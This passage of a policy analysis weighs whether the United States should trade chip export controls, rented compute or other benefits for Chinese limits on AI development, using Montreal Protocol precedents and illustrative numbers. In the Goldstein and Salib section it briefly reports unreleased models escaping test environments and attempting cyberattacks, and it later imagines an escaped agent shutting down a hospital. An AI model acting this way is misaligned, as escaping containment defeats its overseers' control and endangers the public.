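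Dennis and colleagues would share benefits mostly with low- and middle-income countries, which they define as those with an income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. China was just under that line, but they put it with the United States among the "frontier AI states", which would do the sharing. The Multilateral Fund handled a similar case by making Singapore pay in, because it used too many CFCs even though it counted as a developing country. If an AI fund copied that rule, China would probably have to pay into it.

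### What people proposed for the 2026 summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 with AI on the agenda. That day, Townhall published *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* by Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy. Beall proposed a "competition floor", meaning the two countries would coordinate on AI weapons and runaway AI while the United States competed as hard as it could on everything else. He wanted one sentence in the joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and an official on each side with the authority to work out the rest.

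Beall offered no chips, and his plan tightens export controls, though he says Trump should use his leverage over the inputs China needs. The controls would work as leverage only if their severity depended on China's answer. If they will tighten whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to agree to anything.

He also reports that Communist Party advisers, lab directors and security strategists in China made the same complaints in the same order each time: export controls, restrictions on using American compute remotely, and American blacklists of Chinese companies. These complaints give some idea of what Beijing might ask for in a trade. However, his counterparts then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk, and Beall doesn't report that any of them offered to accept limits in exchange for chips.

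Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) contains five proposals for the September talks. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, wanted the two governments to:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems
- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing AI development
- hold regular working-group meetings on how each side uses tests and restrictions
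- declare that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- issue a joint statement from the two presidents.

The incident channel the governments agreed on later that month resembles the first of the five items. None of them involves chips. The Center for American Progress argues that safety work lacks time, "not semiconductors, energy, or capital", and advised both sides not to spend the meeting arguing about export controls.

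Safety research is the item on the list closest to a side-payment. But the think tank says the United States might want to publish such research even if China published nothing, because Americans also benefit if Chinese models are safer. In that case, Washington could get little from China in exchange for it.

A better argument for leaving out chips is that American restraint may itself be what China gets. If Washington slows its labs only on condition that Beijing does the same, China loses the American slowdown by refusing. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country would benefit from everyone else's cuts whether or not it joined. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably worries more about a reckless release by an American lab than about its own companies, and that an uncontrollable model could threaten the Party's rule. If that is right, China might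 accept a deal that offers only American limits in return.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The think tank infers it mostly from the Party's interest in staying in power and from a speech in which Xi said AI should remain "always under human control". A post by Chinese state television set out two principles for the talks: negotiators should distinguish real security threats from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first prove that its rules work on its own companies. Neither principle, as the think tank quotes it, includes a request for chips or money. But the first may be an indirect complaint about chip controls, since Beijing tends to see those as competition.

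The US government floated a plan for labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress cites. That is much less than a slowdown, and China would hardly need a payment to accept it.

### Comparing the possible payments

If Washington did decide to pay, it would have at least eight kinds of benefit to choose from.

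| Payment | Cost to the giver | Can the giver withdraw it? | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | The seller profits, but a rival gains compute and other buyers may wait longer | Only future deliveries | Yes: the same chips can train military models |
| Rented compute | The provider earns rent but ties up capacity | Yes, almost at once | Yes, though the provider can see the size and type of a job |
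| High-bandwidth memory | Manufacturers profit, but Huawei can finish more chips | Only future deliveries | Yes, through those chips |
| Chipmaking equipment | Manufacturers profit, but the United States and its allies lose some of their hold over chip supply | The machines stay; their makers can refuse parts and repairs | Yes, for many kinds of chip |
| Access to models | The provider earns fees, but users may copy a model's abilities by training on its answers | Yes, if the provider keeps the weights | Some, for example in hacking; the provider can block requests |
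| Removal from blacklists | Washington gives up a sanction | Yes, by listing the company again; it keeps what it has bought | Depends on the company |
| Tariff relief | Lost revenue, and more competition for American producers | Yes, usually quickly | None directly |
| Cash | Public money, which Congress must approve | Only instalments not yet paid | Indirect, because it frees up other money |

Only cash and tariff relief would cost the US government much money. Most of the other benefits would earn money for American or allied companies, and their main drawback is that they would strengthen a competitor. Washington would also need the South Korean and Dutch governments to agree to sales of memory and lithography machines. They might be glad to, because their companies are losing sales to China.

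The United States could sell chips to China in yearly batches, much as the Multilateral Fund paid in instalments, and stop if China broke the agreement. China would keep the chips it had already bought, but Belfield argues that advanced chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile them. He expects the largest training runs to use about 10,000 times as much compute by 2030 as GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, so compute would slightly more than triple each year. At that rate, a cluster big enough for today's largest run would have less than a third of the compute needed for the largest run next year, and about a tenth the year after.

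The threat of stopping chip deliveries works less well if the agreement caps training, because the largest permitted run stops growing and the chips China had already bought would remain good enough for it. Those chips might also be enough for a secret run above the cap, which would put the cheating lab ahead of everyone who had kept to the limit. Stopping deliveries would hurt China only after others had discovered the cheating and begun racing again.

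Rented compute avoids part of this problem. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud companies could help enforce AI rules because they already collect a lot of information about their customers. From billing and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell whether a job is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute it has used. The provider can also cut off a customer that breaks the rules. It can't currently tell which data a customer trained on, or whether they ran a particular safety test, unless it has access to their code and data.

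Heim and colleagues' scheme would suit a deal with China, though they weren't writing about one. If a Chinese lab rented American compute, the service would also show whether the lab was keeping to a training cap, but only for jobs run on those machines. The lab could do other work at home. Beall's account suggests there is some demand for rented compute, as restrictions on remote compute came second among the complaints he heard.

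Chinese labs would be taking a big risk if they came to depend on rented compute, because an American company could shut down their work at any time, and Washington could order it to. The same goes for access to models. The easier a benefit is to withdraw, the less China is likely to give up for it. In O'Keefe's general statement of the problem, benefits have to empower the recipient and also survive its defection.

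Removal from a US trade blacklist is worth most to a company that badly needs American technology. The main blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, and American exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. Taking it off if it accepted outside testing would reward the company that took on the burden, without any payment to the Chinese state. But the US government put companies on the list for reasons such as links to the Chinese military, and passing a safety test wouldn't resolve those concerns.

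Tariff relief has no direct military use and Washington can reverse it easily, so it does best on two of the three measures in the table. But the two countries are already bargaining over tariffs to get other things, so trading tariff relief for AI limits would mean giving up something else. Exporters of furniture or batteries would also get most of the benefit, while the labs would still bear the losses from the limits.

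### What would the limits cost a Chinese lab?

When the Multilateral Fund paid China to close its CFC plants, accountants could at least estimate the incremental cost, because they knew how much each plant produced and what the chemicals sold for. The same method can be tried on an AI lab. The dollar figures below are invented, except for the Multilateral Fund's.

Incident reporting is cheap. A lab might spend $2 million a year on ten people who keep records and investigate problems. Chinese companies must already report serious cybersecurity incidents to their government, so perhaps $500,000 of that would be new spending. Money is less able to compensate for telling a foreign government that a Chinese lab's security has failed, a loss that falls more on the Chinese state than on the lab and can't be measured in dollars.

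A required test before release costs more, mainly because of the delay. Suppose the test costs $10 million, of which the lab would have spent $2 million anyway, and delays release by three months. If the new model would have brought in an extra $25 million a month, the lab loses $75 million in sales, and its incremental cost is $83 million. That figure assumes that competitors can release new models during the delay. If American labs face the same delay, fewer customers will leave, and the lab might lose only $30 million in sales, reducing its incremental cost to $38 million. An American commitment to obey the same rule can therefore replace part of the payment.

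The loss from a delay is less certain for an open-weight model, because the developer gives the model away and hopes to gain from paid services, a better reputation or a higher share price. Nobody can say how much of those gains the developer would lose in a three-month delay.

A model might also fail the test. A fund that paid the full value of every failed model would reward labs for building dangerous ones. An AI fund could refuse to compensate labs for failed models, much as the Multilateral Fund refused to pay for converting newer CFC factories. The labs would then bear the risk of failure, which Beijing would see as a drawback of joining.

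The compensation a lab would need for accepting a cap on training is the hardest to estimate, though the lab might give up nothing at first. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a cap of 10²⁶ would allow a run 30 times as large. DeepSeek trained V3 in a little under two months. The larger run would take almost five years on the same cluster, so the cap would not rule out anything such a lab could do in practice. V3 dates from 2024, and Chinese labs now have more compute, so they have less room under the cap than the V3 figures suggest. But a shortage of chips still makes a high cap less restrictive for them.

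Giving the lab chips would make the cap harder to accept. With 30 times the compute, the lab could reach the cap in two months, and from then on complying would mean giving up work it could otherwise do. The Multilateral Fund avoided this problem by paying refrigerator factories to replace CFCs.

Washington could reduce this problem by offering compute for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Inference takes a lot of chips, and a cap on training doesn't restrict it. O'Keefe's list of benefits includes such capacity. But most chips that can run a large model can also help to train one, so renting the capacity would be safer than selling the chips.

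Once a cap stops a lab from building its next model, the lab loses whatever that model would have been worth. Suppose the model had a 90% chance of earning $1 billion, a 9% chance of earning $20 billion, and a 1% chance of being capable enough to be worth $1 trillion. The expected value in billions is 0.9 + 1.8 + 10 = 12.7, and most of it comes from the least likely outcome. If an American negotiator put the chance of the $1 trillion outcome at 0.1% and a Chinese negotiator put it at 3%, their estimates of the loss would be about $3.7 billion and $33 billion, and no audit could show which was right.

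The Chinese state may have more at stake than the lab does, possibly including an interest it wouldn't give up for any payment. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay by a student, draws on the work of William Norris, who studies how states use economic power. One of his conditions for economic pressure to work is that the demand must be in proportion to the pressure, because no economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. Payments probably face the same limit. The essay proposes narrow common rules, such as a ban on AI that modifies itself without human approval, but no payments.

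If the two sides can't agree on a fixed sum, they might still agree on a share of revenue, which wouldn't require them to forecast what the next model would be worth. Under a common cap, neither country would build that model, but American companies would go on earning more than Chinese ones from the better models they already have. Sharing proceeds, an option Dennis and colleagues discuss, could compensate China for some of that difference. If the leading American labs earned $100 billion a year and China received 2% of it for as long as the cap lasted, China would get $2 billion a year, nearly half of what the Multilateral Fund's committee approved for all countries between 1991 and 2025. But Congress would have to agree to send a rival billions of dollars a year, and the money would not make up for whatever the Chinese military had hoped to gain from the next model.

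## The case for pressure before relief

The payments considered so far would make common limits more attractive to China. Washington could also penalize refusal, as the Montreal Protocol's members did when they restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Some American writers would therefore keep or tighten the chip controls until Beijing agrees to limits on its labs.

Supporters of pressure first doubt that talks alone will get far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. It notes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. They did agree with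 the United States in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects them to be far less willing to accept limits on developing AI.

The nuclear comparison only partly supports using pressure. Fear of nuclear war moved the superpowers in 1963, but a shortage of chips doesn't make anyone afraid of AI.

### Goldstein and Salib's argument

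Salib wrote his article of October 2026 with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. In outline, their argument runs like this:

1. AI development should slow down. Unreleased models have broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for a slower pace.
2. Opponents of a slowdown often object that China would carry on and win. Any plan for pacing therefore has to include a deal that China might accept.
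3. China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.
4. The United States is holding China back by restricting its access to chips, which they call throttling. If that continued during a joint slowdown, China would stay second.
5. The United States should therefore offer to stop throttling in exchange for a joint slowdown, and be prepared to throttle if China refuses.

The "threat of throttling" refers at least partly to controls that already exist, though the phrase suggests new ones. *Yeah, No*, from Dog Shirt Daily, a newsletter that carries summaries of Lawfare articles, describes the trade as giving up the American policy of limiting China through chip restrictions. The offer therefore goes well beyond a promise not to add new controls.

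In a passage that Dog Shirt Daily quotes, Goldstein and Salib concede that without throttling, Chinese systems could quickly catch up and might even take the lead. They still think accepting parity is "likely the price" of a safety deal, because neither country seems willing to let the other get far ahead.

How much Washington would give up depends on which restrictions it lifted. With enough Nvidia chips, Chinese labs could catch up to a common cap on training. Allowing sales of lithography machines as well would leave Washington with little to withhold if the deal broke down.

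Some invented numbers show why the threat and the offer have to come together. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth this much to China:

| | US controls stay | US controls end |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps racing | 4 | 8 |
| Both countries slow down | 3 | 6 |

If Washington keeps the controls whatever China does, Beijing gets 4 from racing and 3 from agreeing, so it keeps racing. It also keeps racing if Washington drops the controls unconditionally, because it then gets 8 from racing and 6 from agreeing. But if Washington keeps the controls after a refusal and lifts them after an agreement, Beijing gets 4 from racing and 6 from agreeing, so it agrees.

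Washington might even get a deal by conceding less. Suppose it adds a new control that lowers China's payoff by another 2, then offers to drop only that control if China agrees to limits. Refusing is now worth 2 to China and agreeing is still worth 3, so China agrees, even though the older controls stay and it remains behind. Goldstein and Salib would presumably reply that 3 is far too high a value for permanent second place. That is a judgement about how Chinese leaders think, and Washington has never publicly made them an offer that would test it.

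To accept the deal, the United States would also have to prefer a joint slowdown at parity to a race in which it leads. The current president, Donald Trump, doesn't. He called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Both his administration and Joe Biden's imposed chip controls for reasons other than getting a joint slowdown, so a government that wanted one would be repurposing leverage it inherited.

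### Amodei would slow down and keep the controls

Dario Amodei also thinks a slowdown will eventually need China's participation, but he doesn't want to sell it chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. The first is the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has promised to accept regardless of what other companies do. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

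*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

Amodei hopes that a slowdown would buy an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but the American lead is shorter than that. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If American labs took an extra year to reach those levels and Chinese labs kept up their present speed, the Chinese labs would get there first. Keeping chips from China is one way to prevent that.

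ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because much of their speed comes from following American labs closely. They can train on American models' answers (distillation) and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

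ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But the American labs would still be building, so this wouldn't be pacing. If the American labs instead accepted limits on compute, they would probably lose part of their lead but not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up even a large share of compute shrinks the lead less than one might expect. A country that starts with 16 times its rival's compute and gives up half still has eight times as much.

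If this is right, Goldstein and Salib's second step is doubtful, because the United States could slow down for a while without a deal and so wouldn't need to offer parity. But the estimate depends partly on China staying short of chips, so anyone who relies on it has a reason not to trade the controls away. An American slowdown would also put no new limits on Chinese labs. 80,000 Hours expects whatever is worrying about the best American model to appear in a Chinese one about six months later. A unilateral slowdown might postpone that, but somebody would still have to persuade China to accept limits.

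### Can a control protect a lead and also be for sale?

Washington cannot win concessions from Beijing with a restriction it will never lift. If Amodei's ban on chip sales is meant to be permanent, the main thing the United States can offer at his third step is its own restraint. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in an NPR report republished by KPBS that an obvious question from Beijing's perspective is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington also restricts China's access to compute.

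Washington could get around this by deciding which controls are permanent and which are negotiable. It might never allow exports of lithography machines, for example, but license older chips in return for concessions. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, suggests a version of this for Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip that is still about 30% more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C and that Huawei doesn't expect to match until late 2027. He argues that selling China millions of H200s could upend the race, but that the United States could sell limited numbers, use each shipment as leverage, and keep its overall advantage in compute.

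The leverage is weaker if China expects to get the chips anyway. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A Chinese negotiator who believes him has less reason to accept a cap on training in return for Blackwells today.

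Washington has already shown that it will trade an export control for a concession from China. At a summit in South Korea in October 2025, it suspended its recent "affiliates rule", which had stopped exporters from supplying blacklisted Chinese companies through subsidiaries that weren't on the list. In return, China paused its new restrictions on rare-earth exports, but AI safety wasn't part of the exchange. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, calls the deal a "freeze-for-freeze" that locked in the status quo.

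Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, places US policy between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path could make it harder to use the controls to get a safety deal, because Beijing may not know which controls the US would ease in return, or therefore what it would gain by agreeing to limits.

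### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this. It requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. American authorities say these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

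Investors expected Chinese companies to suffer. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology shares in Hong Kong, fell 13% in two weeks, and Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Alibaba led the fall. Alibaba had rented compute from Megaspeed, a Singaporean company at the centre of an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* cites a Reuters report that tougher American action on chips and distillation was slowing Chinese progress within weeks.

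The same column defends the old arrangement as a deliberate trade-off. Renting compute abroad had drawn Chinese customers away from China's own chipmakers, and it may have let the United States see what data went in and out. Rented compute is also the easiest benefit for a supplier to withdraw, so it would have suited a conditional deal. Washington restricted it without publicly asking for any limit on Chinese labs in return. It could still ask for one, since officials can grant licences as easily as refuse them.

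China's commerce ministry replied the next day that it was strongly dissatisfied and that China would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks. The Chinese account of the meeting also left them out, but it did call for closer coordination on AI safety risks. The two governments were therefore dealing with chip pressure and safety cooperation at the same time, but neither publicly made one depend on the other.

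Beijing does seem to want relief. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". She thinks China's best option is Trump himself, because the new controls come from a divided administration. Xi broke with decades of precedent to welcome him at the airport. China gives up much less by being nice to Trump than it would by capping what its labs may train, and it may keep doing so for as long as that seems to work.

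But the November rule is not a good test of whether pressure can produce a safety deal. GZERO Media attributes the rule mainly to American politics, saying the administration wanted to calm the outcry over Nvidia without antagonising Beijing too much before the summit.

### Retaliation through minerals

China can also apply pressure. It controls 80 to 90% of the production of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles. Fakti's *The US needs China more than it wants* relays a *Foreign Affairs* article in which the economist Adam Posen argues that China can do more damage than the United States can at any level of threat. Posen adds that Washington has already made concessions on tariffs, visas and technology controls to get Beijing to ease its rare-earth restrictions.

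Events in 2025 support him. Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) says that Beijing's rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a détente over technology. According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce. If the threat of a mineral shortage could stop Washington from punishing espionage, it could also stop Washington from tightening controls for the sake of AI safety.

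China has options besides rare earths. It banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips and infrared optics, and of antimony, which goes into ammunition. China later suspended the ban, but The Straits Times reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

Supporters of the controls can answer that this weapon won't last. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, predicts that semiconductor controls will outlast it. There is good reason to expect this, since many countries have rare-earth deposits and can learn to refine them, while only one company makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. But replacing Chinese supplies would be slow and expensive. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, which criticises the controls, predicts that the United States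 will spend hundreds of billions of dollars and many years duplicating only some of the supply chains for critical minerals.

The United States can best withstand retaliation once it has sources of minerals outside China, but its chip controls hurt China most while China can't make enough good chips. If new mines and refineries took ten years and China learned to make enough chips in five, the United States would never have both advantages at once. Until it has other supplies, the credibility of its threats to tighten the controls depends on its willingness to go without Chinese magnets, and in 2025 it backed down.

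### Beijing's reply to Amodei

Pressure may also convince Chinese officials that American talk of safety is an excuse to hold China back. Many reacted to Amodei's essay this way. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times said in an editorial that the essay was full of measures to contain China and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

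Stan reports that the Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

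Stan observes that the ministry responded to one executive's blog as if it were official American policy. Slowing down was not American policy, since Trump rejected the idea that same week. The ministry was closer to right about chips, because two months later the November rule restricted remote access to American chips, as Amodei had asked.

Some Chinese officials may distrust any agreement with a stronger rival. Beall wrote in Townhall that he reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked towards nuclear coordination for more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one person's remark, but if others in Beijing think the same way, more pressure could make an agreement look even more like a step towards defeat.

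Supporters of pressure can fairly reply that Beijing objected to the controls long before anyone proposed trading them for safety. Beijing has also kept talking, and Head Topics reports that since the September summit the two governments have agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious AI incidents. China also has its own reasons to want American labs under limits. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which he called a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

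Unlike a permanent ban on chip sales, Goldstein and Salib's version of pressure also gives Beijing a way to test American motives. If Washington lifted the controls once China accepted limits that others could check, it would be hard to argue that containment was their only purpose. To make the offer credible, an American government would have to state which controls it would lift and which limits it wanted in return. So far, none has publicly done so.

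## The case against trading chips for safety

Some people think Washington should never offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. One group wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety but would keep chips out of the talks. Another opposes any binding agreement with China on AI, whether or not Washington offers anything in return.

### Keeping chips out of the talks

Catherine Thorbecke, who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, writes in The Korea Times that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She wants each government to know which AI risks the other fears and how it is addressing them, because suspicion gives both an excuse to race. Labs could help by disclosing incidents and test results, and experts could help by meeting informally, as Chinese and Western groups have done about a dozen times since 2023. She expects self-interest to be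 enough to make this work without trust.

China seems to have reason to accept some safety measures without being given chips. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese lab escapes a test and shuts down an American hospital. Beijing would badly want to convince Washington that this was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could convince the other of this today. An incident channel is therefore worth having for China even if it gets nothing else in return. China may need no payment to join, because its own benefit may already outweigh the burden, as the condition for joining the Montreal Protocol required.

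Bundling safety with chips can make a safety agreement less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two governments have an 80% chance of agreeing on an incident channel and a 30% chance of settling their dispute over chips. If neither deal takes effect without the other, the chance of getting the channel drops to 30% at most, unless bundling makes the chip dispute easier to settle. Bundling could still make sense for a cap on training. If Beijing had a 2% chance of accepting a cap with nothing in return and a 15% chance of accepting one in exchange for chips, leaving the chips out would be a mistake.

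Offering chips could also delay safety measures China would have taken anyway. If Beijing expects chips in return for requiring safety tests, it has a reason to put off tests it was already planning. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that talks could follow a familiar pattern in which China says it is behind and gets greater concessions as a result.

A dispute about something else could also stop the safety work. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. These cases support Thorbecke's worry, but they also show a limit of her remedy. Nobody had formally tied arms control to Taiwan, yet China suspended the talks. Even if Washington keeps chips off the agenda, Beijing could still walk out over them.

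Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, also thinks the two countries could cooperate without a trade. He argues that neither needs to share its core technology.

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has drafted a plan for such talks with help from OpenAI's model Astra because, he says, in talks about AI "the AI should have a say". His Strategic AI Dialogue would meet four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. It would cover risks that neither country can fully guard against alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation, engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI systems. It would not try to settle the wider competition over technology, and neither side would have to compromise its legitimate security or economic interests. China's military and its ministry of state security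 would take part, because civilian regulators couldn't deal with some of the worst risks.

Bishop would put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge so that the talks had enough authority to produce decisions. But the two men also lead the trade negotiations, and they could hardly forget about tariffs and chips while discussing AI accidents. Choosing them would therefore somewhat weaken the separation between safety and trade talks that the plan is meant to protect. Bishop himself doubts that the politics will allow the plan.

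### No binding deal at all

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, objects to relying on any Chinese commitment. Shortly before the September summit, he said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that nobody could verify whether it kept its promises on AI, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, a deal would slow American labs while Chinese labs carried on, and paying China in chips would give the Chinese labs more computing power to do so.

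This is a serious objection to a cap on training, but it is weak when applied to a channel for reporting incidents. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would know as much as it does now, and it would have given up nothing to set up the channel. The main danger is that officials might take silence as proof that nothing had happened.

That week, Beijing publicly attacked Amodei's version of a slowdown, which would keep the chip controls. It might also refuse a slowdown that came with relief from those controls, but its attack on Amodei's version doesn't show that it would.

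Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. He thinks any talks are complicated because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

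If McGuire is right that China expects to catch up, offering it chips might not help much. A country with that expectation has more to lose from a cap, and more chips would strengthen the expectation. Salib and Goldstein would answer that their deal offers China the parity it would otherwise be racing for. But Beijing may hope for more than parity, in which case the offer would not be enough.

People who distrust agreements with China also cite earlier ones. The Los Angeles Times mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks of the Obama years, both of which Washington came to see as bad for American companies. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security researchers saw Chinese hacking of American companies fall for a while, possibly because of the agreement, but by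 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

These critics would instead rely on the American lead, which Bessent has called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead may help American companies find and fix weaknesses before Chinese models can exploit them. But it doesn't make Chinese labs test their models, and it doesn't address accidents in American labs, which caused most of this year's alarm.

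### What Beijing says about the controls

China's official position is roughly that the United States should lift the controls because they are unjust, not as a reward for good behaviour. This reading is partly an inference from what Chinese leaders object to and what they leave out.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", as quoted by The Korea Times. US chip controls are an obvious target of that criticism because Washington justifies them on national security grounds. Xi did not offer in those remarks to limit Chinese labs in return for chips.

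He made a similar point at the White House in September, saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness between them means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". The Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability* includes that remark, but the article comes from a China Watch supplement, not the newspaper's own reporters. A policy of keeping China several years behind in chips would be hard to reconcile with Wang's definition.

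Beijing also wants a say in writing the rules. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The Associated Press reports that some observers saw the new organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with partners such as Japan, Britain and Australia. Beijing also supports two United Nations initiatives, and this September Xi urged the BRICS group of emerging economies to speed up work on global AI governance.

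The new organisation might let China accept international rules without seeming to give in to American ones. But it can't deliver a chips-for-safety trade, because only Washington can lift American export controls.

A government can believe it is owed something and still bargain for it. China and India thought rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should pay to repair it, yet both accepted yearly limits and outside checks in return for the money. In October 2025 Beijing paused its new rare-earth restrictions when Washington suspended the affiliates rule. But those restrictions were a countermeasure, so China could say that both sides had stopped hurting each other. Accepting a cap on its labs in exchange for chips would be harder to defend at home, because China would be making a concession to end what it sees as a wrong.

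Beijing may also doubt that it needs to make concessions. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. A negotiator who believed that would wait for a better offer.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. About nine officials from each side met for seven hours, according to Bloomberg News' *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). Elizabeth Kelly, head of the US AI Safety Institute, led an American presentation on evaluating and monitoring models. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, sat opposite her. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment took this as a sign that China saw the meeting as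 part of managing relations with Washington, whereas the Americans saw it as part of managing AI risks.

The Chinese officials complained about export controls and American limits on investment in China, while the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, including in ways that threatened human rights. The two sides reached no concrete agreement and set no date for another meeting.

Soon after the talks, two Biden administration officials told Bloomberg News that the discussions had been cordial and had prepared the way for more. But two years later, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

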